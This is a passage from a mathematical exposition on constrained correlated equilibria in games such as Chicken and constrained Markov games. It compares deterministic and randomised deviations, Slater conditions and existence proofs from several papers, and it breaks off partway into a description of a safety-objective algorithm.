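When the minimum total payoff is 12, the constrained game keeps every original equilibrium that meets the minimum, as the inclusion result requires, and adds many policies that were not equilibria before. Some of these give each player 7.70, compared with 7.14 in the best symmetric equilibrium of the original game. At a minimum of 14, mutual peace also becomes an equilibrium and gives each player 8. At 15, none of the original equilibria remain, so in every equilibrium of the constrained game at least one player would gain from a deviation that the minimum forbids.

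A short calculation shows where the 7.70 comes from. Consider policies that never recommend a crash, put probability $y$ on $(P,P)$ and split the rest evenly between $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$. Each player then expects $6.5 + 1.5y$. A player can disobey deterministically in three ways:

- Always playing P never pays, because it only swaps payoffs of 10 for payoffs of 8.
- Always playing A pays once $y$ exceeds 3/7, but it lowers the total to $13(1+y)/2$. That is below 12 as long as $y$ is less than 11/13, or about 0.85.
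- Doing the opposite of every recommendation changes the total to $8 + 5y$, which is below 12 as long as $y$ is less than 0.8.

For any $y$ from 3/7 up to but not including 0.8, the floor rules out every deviation that would raise a player's payoff. At 0.8, doing the opposite becomes feasible and raises the disobedient player's payoff from 7.7 to 8.8. Equilibrium payoffs can therefore get arbitrarily close to 7.7 each but cannot reach it.

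The limit comes from a player who does the opposite of every recommendation. If $y$ is 0.82, a player who switches to aggression when told P, and otherwise obeys, brings the total down to 11.83, which is infeasible. If the same player also backs down when told A, the total is 12.1, which is feasible. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium it is enough to check one recommendation at a time, because a combined deviation can raise a player's payoff only if one of its parts does. Boufous and colleagues show that this is not enough under constraints. In their example the players of Chicken see partial signals, and only certain pairs of strategies are permitted. In one permitted pair Row expects 3.67 and cannot gain from any feasible change in its response to a single signal, but changing both responses at once is feasible and raises its payoff to 4.33.

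Their plot for a floor of 12 also shows that the set of constrained equilibria need not be convex. The 7.4 policy from the opening section, with 3/5 on $(P,P)$ and 1/5 on each of $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$, is an equilibrium under this floor. If a player always played A, the total would fall to 10.4, and if it did the opposite of what it was told, the total would fall to 11, so both deviations are infeasible. The lopsided policy, in which Row is always aggressive and Column always gives way, is also an equilibrium. Suppose the mediator uses the 7.4 policy a quarter of the time and the lopsided one otherwise, without telling the players which. The probabilities become 0.15 for $(P,P)$, 0.05 for $(P,A)$ and 0.8 for $(A,P)$. If Row now plays A whenever told P, it gains 0.15 and the total is 12.35, which meets the floor. This deviation was infeasible under the 7.4 policy, but the mixture lowers the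 risk of a crash enough to allow it, so the average of the two equilibria is not an equilibrium.

The same three deviations determine the whole set of symmetric constrained equilibria at each floor. At $t = 12$ the set's area is 0.0872, about 110% of its area without a floor, because the floor removes 39% of the original equilibria but adds more than it removes. At floors of 13, 14 and 15 the area is 76%, 34% and 8% of the original.

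### When players can randomise their deviations

Most of these added equilibria depend on a rule that players must either always follow a recommendation or always break it. With a floor of 14, a player who switches from mutual peace to A for certain lowers the total from 16 to 13, which is infeasible. A player who switches with probability 2/3 lowers the total to exactly 14, which is allowed, and expects 9.33 instead of 8, while the opponent's expected payoff falls to 4.67. Mutual peace is therefore an equilibrium only if such partial switches are ruled out.

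This is an instance of the earlier argument that, with randomised deviations, a limit can add equilibria only where it binds. Because payoffs and totals are both linear in the probabilities, the argument also shows how far a player can go. If a policy has total $T > t$ and a profitable deviation would lower the total to $T' < t$, the player can still use that deviation with any probability

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T-t}{T-T'}.$$

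The right-hand side is positive, so any equilibrium that the floor adds must have a total of exactly $t$.

The 7.4 policy has a total payoff of 14.8, which would fall to 10.4 if one player always played A. With a floor of 12, a player can therefore switch to A in up to 64% of the cases in which the mediator recommends P, and gain 0.38. Close to the 7.70 limit, a player can switch in about 92% of those cases and gain about 1.19, so the floor does little to limit switching.

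Boufous and colleagues also considered players who deviate by randomising for themselves. They prove that allowing this adds no equilibrium distributions, and they give an example in which it removes one. Row chooses up or down, Column chooses left or right, and the constraint requires up-left to have positive probability. Up-left gives both players 0, while Row could get 2 by going down. If deviations must be deterministic, up-left is an equilibrium, because either player switching would reduce its probability to zero and break the constraint. If Row can toss a coin instead, up-left still happens half the time and Row expects 1, so up-left is no longer an equilibrium. They did not rerun the Chicken experiments with this kind of deviation.

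Ni and colleagues credit Chen, Ma and Zhou's *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (2022) with the general point that deterministic deviations give a weaker equilibrium concept once there are constraints. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) includes randomised deviations in its definition for the same reason.

To find out what the floor of Chicken really adds, it helps to list what each kind of disobedience by Row does to Row's own payoff and to the total:

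| Row's change | Effect on Row's payoff | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Told P, plays A | $2p(P,P) - 3p(P,A)$ | $-3p(P,P) - 13p(P,A)$ |
| Told A, plays P | $3p(A,A) - 2p(A,P)$ | $3p(A,P) + 13p(A,A)$ |

When the total is exactly $t$, Row cannot lower it. Row can still be aggressive when told P, but only by backing down when told A often enough to make up the loss. Suppose the first change pays and the second does not. If Row mixes them in the proportion that keeps the total constant, the combination fails to pay when

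$$[\,2p(P,P) - 3p(P,A)\,]\,[\,3p(A,P) + 13p(A,A)\,] \le [\,2p(A,P) - 3p(A,A)\,]\,[\,3p(P,P) + 13p(P,A)\,].$$

Most of the terms cancel when multiplied out, which leaves

$$p(P,P)\,p(A,A) \le p(P,A)\,p(A,P).$$

The condition for Column is the same. A policy whose total is exactly $t$ is therefore a constrained correlated equilibrium, with randomised deviations allowed, when this inequality holds and neither player gains by backing down when told A. The two sides are equal if the recommendations are independent. Otherwise, the recommendations must tend towards opposite actions, so that an opponent is no more likely to be peaceful when a player is told P than when that player is told A. If the reverse were true, a player could profit by shifting aggression from one case to the other without changing the total.

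A floor of 12 or less adds no equilibria at all. A new one would need some player who gains by playing A when told P, say Row, so $2p(P,P) > 3p(P,A)$. Column must not gain by backing down, so $2p(P,A) \ge 3p(A,A)$. Together these give $p(P,P) > \tfrac{9}{4}\,p(A,A)$. The product inequality also implies that $p(P,A) + p(A,P)$ is at least $2\sqrt{p(P,P)\,p(A,A)}$. As all four probabilities sum to 1, it follows that

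$$\sqrt{p(P,P)} + \sqrt{p(A,A)} \le 1.$$

Since the first root is more than one and a half times the second, $p(A,A)$ must be below 4/25. The total payoff, $13 + 3p(P,P) - 13p(A,A)$, is therefore more than $13 - 6.25 \times 4/25 = 12$. A new equilibrium must have a total of exactly $t$, so $t$ must be above 12. The 7.70 at a floor of 12 therefore depends entirely on the restriction to deterministic deviations.

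Higher floors add equilibria. When the floor $t$ is at least 13, the mediator can avoid crashes entirely, which makes the left side of the product inequality zero. Any policy without crashes that puts probability exactly $(t-13)/3$ on $(P,P)$ is then an equilibrium, however it divides the remaining probability between $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$.

At $t = 15$, for example, one such policy puts probability 2/3 on $(P,P)$ and 1/6 on each of $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$. Each player expects $8 \times 2/3 + 13 \times 1/6 = 7.5$, so the total is exactly 15. Suppose Row plays A with probability $\alpha$ when told P, and plays P with probability $\beta$ when told A. Switching to A raises Row's expected payoff by $\tfrac{5}{6}\alpha$ but lowers the total by $\tfrac{25}{6}\alpha$. Switching to P lowers Row's expected payoff by $\tfrac{1}{3}\beta$ and raises the total by $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta$. To stay feasible, Row must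 keep $\alpha$ at or below $0.12\beta$, so its net gain is at most $0.1\beta - 0.333\beta$, which is never positive. The same argument applies to Column, so the policy is an equilibrium, and it gives each player more than the best symmetric equilibrium without a floor.

| Floor $t$ | Area, deterministic deviations only | Highest equal payoff | Area, randomised deviations too | Highest equal payoff |
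|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 110% | 7.70 (approached) | 61% | 7.14 |
| 13 | 76% | 8 (approached) | 24% | 7.14 |
| 14 | 34% | 8 | 1.2% | 7.14 |
| 15 | 8% | 8 | 0% | 7.50 |

The areas are shares of the region that the symmetric equilibria cover without a floor. With randomised deviations, the equilibria added at floors of 13, 14 and 15 have no area because they lie on the line where the players' total equals the floor. The added equilibria improve on the best original equilibrium only when the floor is above 14.29. From there up to a floor of 16, the players' total in every equilibrium equals the floor.

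Randomised deviations do not restore convexity. Bernasconi and colleagues prove this with a two-player game. Row and Column each have two actions and share one cost, which must be at most 0. Column's payoff is 1 if Row plays its first action and Column plays its second, and 0 otherwise. Row's payoff is always 0. The cost is 1 if Row plays its first action and Column plays its second, −1/2 if both play their first, and −1 whenever Row plays its second.

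In one equilibrium, Row always plays its first action and Column plays its second a third of the time. The expected cost is 0, so Column cannot play its second action any more often. In another, Row always plays its second action and Column its first, and Column earns nothing whatever it does. A fifty-fifty mixture of the two has an expected cost of −1/2. Column can use this slack to always play its second action, which raises its payoff from 1/6 to 1/2 and brings the cost back to 0. The same thing happens in Chicken at a floor of 14 if the mediator mixes a new equilibrium on the floor with the best symmetric one above it. The slack in the mixture gives a player a feasible way to gain, which neither equilibrium did.

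### Who stops the infeasible deviations

In every equilibrium that the floor adds, at least one player could gain by disobeying. Boufous and colleagues suggest that constraints can help players coordinate and can guarantee a level of total payoff. In Chicken, though, a guaranteed total above 14.29 is an assumption of the model. If nothing enforces the floor, a player told P under the 7.5 policy gains by playing A. The total falls from 15 to 10.83 if one player always does this, and to zero if both do, because they then crash every time.

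Braouezec and Kiani (2023), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, examine where such a limit might come from. They compare games in which each player has its own limit, which may depend on what the others do, with games in which every player also agrees to respect the others' limits. The agreement leaves each player fewer ways to deviate, so all the old equilibria remain and new ones can appear. The same mechanism is at work in Chicken, although they consider only players who do not randomise and do not compare games with and without a limit.

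In one of their examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each wants its own number to be as small as possible. The first must keep the sum at or below 1, and the second must keep it at or above 1/2. If each player respects only its own limit, the only equilibrium is for the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1/2. If both respect both limits, every pair of numbers that adds up to 1/2 is an equilibrium, including the one in which the first player chooses 1/2 and the second chooses 0.

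In Chicken, too, the floor doesn't determine a single equilibrium. At a floor of 15, an equilibrium without crashes puts 2/3 on $(P,P)$ and can divide the last third in any way between the two outcomes where only one player plays $P$. The payoffs range from 8.67 for Row and 6.33 for Column to the reverse. Someone still has to choose among these equilibria, and the two players rank them in opposite order.

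Braouezec and Kiani distinguish two ways of holding players to an agreement. Under external coercion, an authority can fine anyone who breaks the rule. Under internal coercion, as in many international treaties, members restrain themselves and nobody can fine those that don't. They assume the players have already reached a binding agreement, and they do not model how. Their result therefore describes what an agreement would make possible, but it gives no reason to expect the players to keep it. In Chicken played once, a player loses nothing by breaking a voluntary promise.

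Fines could enforce the 7.5 policy, but as with the 7.4 policy, the authority would have to see the mediator's recommendations. A player told P faces a peaceful opponent four times out of five, so switching to A gains $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ on average. A fine of more than 1 for each act of disobedience would deter this. An authority that can see the recommendations has little need for the floor, because it can fine disobedience directly, and the policy then becomes an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the game with fines.

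An authority that sees only the total payoff cannot tell which player was the aggressor, because the total is 13 either way. If the players crash, the authority knows that someone disobeyed, since the policy never recommends a crash, but it does not know who.

Watching each player's actions over many rounds would help detect disobedience, but slowly. Suppose the players repeat the 7.5 policy, and Row switches to A 6% of the time when it hears P. Row gains 0.05 per round, and its rate of aggression rises from 16.7% to 21.7%. It takes about 220 rounds for that difference to reach two standard errors, and by then Row has gained about 11. A larger violation would show up sooner, so partial disobedience, which is important in the definition of equilibrium, is the hardest kind to detect.

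Under this definition, a policy can also count as an equilibrium only because the constraint rules out every alternative. Boufous and colleagues give the example of two drivers meeting at an intersection, where a signal shows green to one and red to the other. If the constraint is that drivers go on green and wait on red, only one pair of strategies is permitted. That pair is the only constrained equilibrium, because neither driver has a feasible alternative. If the constraint requires only that exactly one driver goes, there is a second equilibrium in which drivers go on red and wait on green.

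Here drivers want to follow the ordinary rule anyway, because a driver facing red expects the other to go. The definition of a constrained correlated equilibrium does not require players to want to follow the rules. If the rules of Chicken permitted only mutual aggression, that would also be a constrained correlated equilibrium, even though either player could gain 3 by backing down.

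## A game with permitted policies but no equilibrium

In Chicken, at least one constrained equilibrium existed for every minimum total payoff that the players could meet. Feasibility does not guarantee an equilibrium when each player has its own limit. Ni and colleagues give a one-shot game with many feasible policies, none of which is an equilibrium.

Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. Both earn 1 if Player 1 chooses 1 and Player 2 chooses 2, and both earn 0 otherwise. Their rewards are therefore identical, but their constraints differ. Player 1 needs the outcome (1,1) to have a probability of at least 1/2, and Player 2 needs (1,2) to have a probability of at least 1/3. Equivalently, Player 1 incurs a cost of 1 whenever the outcome is not (1,1), and Player 2 incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is not (1,2), with thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 on their respective expected costs.

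A joint policy consists of four probabilities:

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | $x$ | $y$ |
| **Player 1 plays 2** | $z$ | $w$ |

Each player's expected reward is $y$, and a policy is feasible if $x \ge 1/2$ and $y \ge 1/3$.

### Why Player 2 always deviates

The policy with $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.4$ is feasible and gives each player 0.4. If Player 2 ignores its recommendations and always plays 2, the outcome is always (1,2) and Player 2 earns 1. The outcome (1,1) then never happens, which violates Player 1's requirement. But a deviation by Player 2 has to meet only Player 2's own requirement, and this one meets it by a wider margin than the original policy did.

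The same deviation works against every feasible policy. It raises the probability of (1,2) from $y$ to $x + y$, so Player 2 gains $x$, which is at least 1/2. The game therefore has no constrained correlated equilibrium and no constrained Nash equilibrium. This remains true if the players are restricted to deterministic deviations, because always playing 2 is deterministic.

Player 1 also earns more after the deviation, but it cannot meet its limit, because the outcome (1,1) is impossible when Player 2 always plays 2.

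Threats can restore an equilibrium if the players repeat the game forever and remember past play. Suppose they alternate between (1,1) and (1,2), starting with (1,1), and Player 1 switches to action 2 forever if Player 2 ever plays 2 out of turn. By doing so, Player 2 would gain one reward and lose all later ones. If each step counts for $\alpha$ times as much as the one before, Player 2 does not benefit from deviating when $\alpha$ is at least about 0.62, and the discounted shares of the two outcomes meet both requirements. Player 1 would also lose its own rewards by carrying out the threat, so Player 2 might not believe it.

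### Changing Player 1's requirement

Now suppose Player 1 needs (1,1) with probability at least $c$ instead of 1/2. At $c = 0$, this constraint always holds, and always playing (1,2) is an equilibrium that gives each player 1. For $0 < c \le 2/3$, every feasible policy has $x \ge c > 0$, so Player 2 can still gain $x$ and no equilibrium exists. For $c > 2/3$, no policy is feasible because the two players' required probabilities add up to more than 1.

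| Requirement $c$ | Share of all policies that are feasible | Equilibrium rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 28% | no equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | no equilibrium |
| 2/3 | one policy | no equilibrium |
| above 2/3 | none | no equilibrium |

The shares are volumes, equal to $(2/3 - c)^3$. Raising $c$ from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes which policies are feasible, yet it removes every equilibrium. A designer who checked only that many policies met the limits would miss this.

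A very small requirement does little harm in practice, though. With $c = 0.01$, the players can put 0.01 on (1,1) and 0.99 on (1,2), and Player 2 then gains only 0.01 by deviating. In general, $c$ is the smallest gain from deviating that a feasible policy can leave Player 2. At $c = 1/2$, Player 2 can at least double its reward by deviating from any feasible policy, so even an approximate equilibrium exists only if the approximation is very loose.

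### Applying both requirements to both players

Suppose instead that the constraints are common, so that each player's deviations must meet both requirements. With $c = 1/2$, the policy that puts 1/2 on (1,1) and 1/2 on (1,2) is now an equilibrium. Player 1 is always told to play 1, and switching to 2 could only lower its reward. Player 2 can only move probability between (1,1) and (1,2), and since (1,1) needs at least 1/2, it cannot raise (1,2) above 1/2.

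This version has other equilibria. Player 2 can gain whenever $x$ is above 1/2, and Player 1 can gain whenever $w$ is above 0, by playing 1 when told 2. The equilibria are therefore the feasible policies with $x = 1/2$ and $w = 0$, and they give each player a reward between 1/3 and 1/2. The same argument shows that equilibria exist for every $c$ up to 2/3, with a best reward of $1 - c$.

None of these policies is an equilibrium of the original game when $c$ is above 0. Without constraints, the correlated equilibria put all the probability on (1,2) and (2,1), so they never produce (1,1). The new equilibria therefore depend on something making Player 2 respect a limit that protects Player 1.

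Because the players have identical rewards, the feasible policy with the highest reward would be an equilibrium if the constraints were common to both players. Any feasible and profitable deviation would lead to a feasible policy with an even higher reward, which is impossible. Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, prove a related result for Markov games in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its policy, up to an error $\alpha$. These games have an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium whenever some stationary policy, one that uses the same decision rule at every step, is feasible. A result of this kind cannot hold for playerwise constraints in general, because in Ni and colleagues' game the common reward tracks both players' gains exactly and feasible policies exist, but Player 2 can always gain at least 1/2 by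 changing its policy.

### Four requirements that leave one policy

Ni and colleagues' other example keeps the same rewards but adds constraints, common to all players, that each of the four outcomes have a probability of at least 1/4. Only the uniform policy is feasible, and it gives each player an expected reward of 1/4.

Player 1 would earn 1/2 by always playing 1, but this deviation is infeasible because (2,1) and (2,2) would never happen. The only feasible deviations, such as doing the opposite of every recommendation, produce the uniform policy again, so no player gains from them. The uniform policy is therefore an equilibrium.

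If each outcome must have probability at least $c$, the feasible set has $(1-4c)^3$ of its original volume, which is 22% at $c = 0.1$ and 0.8% at $c = 0.2$. An equilibrium exists for every $c$ from 0 to 1/4. One equilibrium assigns probability $c$ to every outcome except (1,2), which gets the remaining $1 - 3c$. Player 2 could gain only by taking probability from (1,1), and Player 1 only by taking it from (2,2), but both outcomes are already at their minimum probability. The best equilibrium reward falls steadily from 1 to 1/4 as $c$ rises.

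The size of the feasible set is thus a poor guide to whether an equilibrium exists. A single feasible policy is enough to guarantee one here under common constraints, but under playerwise constraints, 28% of all policies can be feasible and none of them an equilibrium.

### Slater conditions

Altman and Shwartz's existence theorem avoids this problem by assuming the strong Slater condition. In Ni and colleagues' version, for every player $i$ and every joint policy $\pi$, feasible or not, some deviation $\phi$ must satisfy

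$$C^i(\phi \circ \pi) < \tau^i,$$

and if the player has several costs, the same deviation must keep all of them below their thresholds. The game with two separate requirements fails this test. If both players always play 2, Player 1 can change the outcome only to (1,2) and Player 2 only to (2,1), so neither can meet its requirement alone.

Slack prevents a small change in the other players' policies from leaving a player with no feasible policy. Suppose the players randomise independently and Player 2 plays 1 with probability $q$. Player 1 can then make (1,1) happen with probability at most $q$. At $q = 0.5$ it can just meet its requirement by always playing 1, but at $q = 0.499$ it has no feasible policy. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023), by François Dufour and Tomás Prieto-Rumeau, proves that a Slater condition rules out such jumps. If the other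 players' policies approach a limit, any feasible reply to that limit is the limit of feasible replies to the policies approaching it. A player can construct those replies by mixing in a little of a policy whose slack offsets the effect of the others' small changes.

Ni and colleagues call the strong condition necessary for playerwise constraints. Their example shows that feasibility alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, so an existence theorem cannot simply drop the condition. But a game can have an equilibrium without satisfying it. At $c = 0$ the strong condition still fails, because Player 2 cannot meet its requirement if Player 1 always plays 2, yet the game has an equilibrium.

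For common constraints, Ni and colleagues propose a weaker condition that applies only to feasible policies at which some threshold binds. At each such policy, every player must have a mixture of deviations that meets the thresholds and gives positive probability to each of the player's deterministic deviations. The mixture may meet the thresholds with no slack.

The uniform example satisfies this. Each player has four deterministic deviations, counting obedience: always obey, always play 1, always play 2, and do the opposite of every recommendation. Choosing among them with equal probability leads back to the uniform policy. (The printed proof lists "always play 2" twice and omits the opposite rule. With that list the calculation would fail, since the probability of (1,1) under Player 1's mixture would be 3/16.)

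But an equilibrium can also exist without the weaker condition. One equilibrium in the common version of the earlier game puts probability 1/2 on each of (1,1) and (1,2). If Player 1 switches to always playing 2 with any positive probability, the probability of (1,1) falls below 1/2, and none of Player 1's other deviations can raise it back to 1/2. So no mixture that includes every deviation is feasible, and the condition fails at this equilibrium.

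### Which deviations need checking

In a game with many steps, a player could use the full history of play to decide how to deviate from its recommendations. Ni and colleagues prove that allowing such deviations does not change which policies are constrained correlated equilibria, so it is enough to check randomised deviations that depend only on the current step, state and recommendation.

The proof replaces a rule that uses memory with one that doesn't. Suppose a player reaches a certain state half the time after a good first step and half the time after a bad one, and disobeys there only after the bad one. Disobeying half the time in that state, whatever happened earlier, produces the same frequencies of states and joint actions, because the mediator's recommendations depend only on the step and the state, so knowing the past doesn't help predict what the other players will do. Expected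 reward and cost depend only on these frequencies, so they are the same under both rules. The equivalence between randomised deviations and random choices among deterministic ones then follows from a standard result about single decision-makers.

Listing the deterministic rules is rarely practical. A player with two actions in a game with ten states and ten steps has $2^{200}$ of them, or about $10^{60}$. The memoryless randomised rules are easier to work with because, for a given joint policy, a player's best feasible deviation is the solution of a linear programme. Its unknowns are how often each combination of step, state, recommended action and actual action occurs. The same example has 400 unknowns. A designer can therefore check a proposed equilibrium by solving one programme per player, although finding an equilibrium can be much harder.

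Ni and colleagues note that their result contradicts a conjecture by Yang Cai and colleagues, who expected that ignoring deviations that use memory would give a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### The existence proof for common constraints

Ni and colleagues' main theorem is that a Markov game with common constraints has a constrained correlated equilibrium if it satisfies their weaker condition. They prove it by looking for a policy that no player wants to adjust.

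It starts from the set of feasible occupancy measures, which is convex. For each feasible policy and each player $i$, a linear programme finds the best feasible mixture of deterministic deviations. Let $G_i$ be the gain from that mixture, $d$ the current occupancy measure and $d^i$ the one after the deviation. The proof then moves part of the way towards the deviation:

$$d \;\to\; \left(1 - \frac{G_i}{2H}\right) d + \frac{G_i}{2H}\, d^i.$$

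The reward per step is at most 1, so $G_i$ is at most $H$ and the move never goes more than halfway. Because the constraints are common, $d^i$ is feasible for everyone, and so is any average of $d$ and $d^i$. This step fails with playerwise constraints, as in the first example, where player 2's deviation leaves the feasible set.

The weaker Slater condition is meant to make the best gain change continuously with the policy. The proof then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns rules that assign to each point of a closed, bounded convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. If the assigned subsets do not change too abruptly, some point belongs to its own assigned subset. At such a point, $d$ stays where it is, and the proof concludes that no player can gain.

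The printed proof has a gap here because it combines the players' moves by taking the union of their sets. A point in the union may be a fixed point for only one player, but the proof treats it as one for every player. Kakutani's theorem also requires convex sets, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

In one-shot games, averaging the players' moves closes this gap. One player's move cannot cancel out another's at the fixed point, because each deviation changes only that player's own action, independently of the others. If players kept applying their deviations at independent random times, any distribution that the whole process left unchanged would also be unchanged by each player's moves alone. So if the average move is zero, each player's move is zero and no player gains from deviating. Games with several states need a further argument, because an occupancy measure does not determine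 what players would do in states they never reach. A deviation may lead to those states, and what happens there affects whether the player gains from it.

### Deviations that suddenly become infeasible

Boufous and colleagues state a theorem that a one-shot game has a constrained correlated equilibrium if its set of feasible distributions is non-empty, convex and closed. The theorem does not require a Slater condition. They consider only deterministic deviations, which makes an equilibrium easier to obtain.

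They show with an example that convexity matters. The row player chooses up or down and the column player left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 0, 5 |

The constraint requires the players to put all the probability on one outcome. None of the four feasible distributions is an equilibrium, because in each one a player gains by switching. Row gains by moving from up-left to down-left, Column from down-left to down-right, Row from down-right to up-right, and Column from up-right to up-left. Allowing mixtures of the four distributions makes the feasible set convex and restores the game's ordinary equilibrium, in which Row plays up with probability 5/6 and Column plays left with probability 1/2.

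The proof by Boufous and colleagues uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires a continuous function from a closed, bounded convex set to itself. Their function moves each distribution towards the results of the feasible deviations, weighted in proportion to the deviating player's gain. They argue that the function is continuous because it combines continuous functions. But the set of feasible deviations depends on the distribution, so a term can suddenly drop out of the sum.

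This happens in Chicken when the minimum total payoff is 13. At mutual peace, either player can gain 2 by switching to A, which brings the total to exactly 13. Each player has two deterministic rules that make this switch: always playing A, and doing the opposite of the recommendation. The function therefore puts 1/9 on $(P,P)$ and 4/9 on each of $(A,P)$ and $(P,A)$.

Moving a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from $(P,P)$ to $(P,A)$ makes Row's deviations infeasible, because if Row switches to A, the players crash with probability $\varepsilon$ and the total falls to $13 - 13\varepsilon$. Column's deviations remain feasible. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the function approaches a distribution with 1/5 on $(P,P)$ and 4/5 on $(P,A)$, and the weight on $(A,P)$ is zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that weight jumps to 4/9, so the function is not continuous and Brouwer's theorem does not apply.

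Chicken does have equilibria at a minimum of 13, so the example does not refute the theorem, and a different proof might establish it in general. The final step of the printed proof also does not account for the possibility that one player's move offsets another's, but the argument from independent moves deals with that.

Randomised deviations remove the jump in this example. With $\varepsilon$ on $(P,A)$, Row may still switch to A with probability

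$$\frac{3 - 3\varepsilon}{3 + 10\varepsilon},$$

which is about 0.96 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Row's best feasible gain now changes gradually, because mutual peace has slack. At policies with no slack, the gain can still jump, which is why Ni and colleagues add a condition for exactly those policies.

### Approximate and weak equilibria

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak look for stationary equilibria in discounted games whose states may form a continuum, such as all the positions of a vehicle. They point to a counterexample by Yehuda Levy and Andrew McLennan showing that even games without constraints can lack an exact stationary Nash equilibrium in this setting.

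Jaśkiewicz and Nowak therefore use a weaker solution concept, approximate equilibrium, in which costs may exceed their thresholds by up to $\varepsilon$ and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a deviation that meets the original thresholds. They prove that a stationary approximate equilibrium exists for every positive $\varepsilon$ if costs and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the players' actions and each player can always meet its own thresholds.

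The proof divides the states into countably many groups within which costs and transitions are nearly the same. It treats each group as a single state, relaxes every threshold by $\varepsilon/2$, and applies an existence theorem for games with countably many states. Translating the result back to the original game adds errors of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The paper leaves open whether the players can meet the original thresholds exactly while gaining at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

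Jaśkiewicz and Nowak remark that this result does not need the Slater condition. They state their assumption with strict slack, but relaxing the thresholds creates slack anyway, so the proof works even if each player can only just meet its thresholds, provided it can do so whatever the others do. The game with two separate requirements shows that this last condition is essential. Suppose the players repeat that game forever with a stationary policy. Player 1 may fall short by $\varepsilon$, so $x \ge 1/2 - \varepsilon$. Player 2 can gain $x$ by always playing 2, so $x \le \varepsilon$. Both can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4, which is half of Player 1's requirement.

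Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that an exact stationary weak correlated equilibrium exists, in which players accept or reject the mediator's whole plan in advance. The result requires a uniform Slater condition, meaning that a single positive margin works for every player against all stationary policies of the others. With finitely many states and actions and discounted costs, the strong Slater condition already implies such a margin, but with infinitely many states the slack could shrink towards zero.

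Their proof takes the limit of a sequence of approximate equilibria with smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$. Players randomise independently in each approximate equilibrium, but their choices can be correlated in the limit. For example, if each successive policy switches more rapidly between (left, right) and (right, left) as the state varies, the limit is a fifty-fifty mixture of the two in every state. The theorem therefore gives a correlated equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium. The game with two requirements has no equilibrium even under this weaker definition, because Player 2 can decide in advance to ignore the recommendations and always play 2.

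Players do not need to correlate their actions when the game is additive, meaning that each player's action contributes separately to costs and to transition probabilities. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021), also by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, proves that two-player games of this kind have an exact stationary constrained Nash equilibrium under the usual Slater condition, without assuming a uniform margin. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak recover much of this result from their own, since players in an additive game can replace a weak correlated equilibrium with independent randomising at the same frequencies. The theorem does not cover the second road crossing. Its transitions are additive, since each aggressive driver adds 0.2 to the risk of an unsafe state, but its Chicken payoffs are not, because what a driver gains from aggression depends on what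 the other driver does.

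## Three simulated games with limits fixed in advance

Even when a feasible equilibrium exists, a designer has to choose the threshold and then find a policy that meets it. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works in three small simulated games. They compared limits fixed in advance, fixed penalties for unsafe states, and their own method, which sets no limit.

They object that a designer must choose the limit blindly, and they warn that the limit may shrink the set of correlated equilibria or empty it. Their constrained method adds the limit to the equilibrium conditions of the original game, so it searches for a correlated equilibrium that is also feasible. There may be no such equilibrium even when many policies are feasible, as the second road crossing showed for drivers who ignore the state.

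### The games and their requirements

In Fair Gamble, two gamblers each choose a number from 0 to 2, and the two numbers determine which of three games they play. The first game pays nothing, the second moves 0.5 from one gambler to the other at random, and the third moves 1. The safety requirement is to avoid the third game.

In Hunters, three hunters each decide whether to hunt or guard their village. A hunter who leaves the village to hunt earns a reward of 1 and gives the others 0.1. A hunter who guards earns 0.5 for everyone. A hunter who is already outside and keeps hunting earns 0.5 and reduces each of the others' rewards by 0.5. If fewer than two hunters guard, the hunters receive a penalty of 3. The safety requirement is that at least two hunters stay in the village.

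In Collect and Explore, three agents in a forest share all rewards. Exploring adds 1 and collecting food nearby adds 0.3, but only one agent can go out at a time. If several try, one is chosen at random. The safety requirement is that agent 1 never goes out.

Each game also has a frequency requirement, such as playing the third game 10% of the time, and a fairness requirement, such as playing the first two games equally often. The limit for each of these requirements applies to the distance from the target.

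Zhang and colleagues measure unsafe time by adding up the expected visits to unsafe states, with each step counting for 0.99 times as much as the one before. A game spent entirely in unsafe states would total 100, so their limits of 0.05, 5 and 25 correspond to 0.05%, 5% and 25% of discounted time. The first step counts for 1, so no policy can meet the 0.05 limit if a game starts in an unsafe state with probability above 0.05. The game descriptions don't specify the starting state.

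### Making safety the objective

Their alternative makes equilibrium the constraint and safety the objective. It minimises visits to unsafe states over all correlated equilibria of the original game.

Because the equilibrium conditions are nonlinear when the policy and the future values are both unknown, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps an estimate $Q^i(s,a)$ of what player $i$ will earn in total if the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow the current policy afterwards. With these estimates held fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the discounted occupancy measure $d$:

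$$\sum_{a^{-i}} d(s,a^i,a^{-i})\,[\,Q^i(s,b,a^{-i}) - Q^i(s,a^i,a^{-i})\,] \le 0$$

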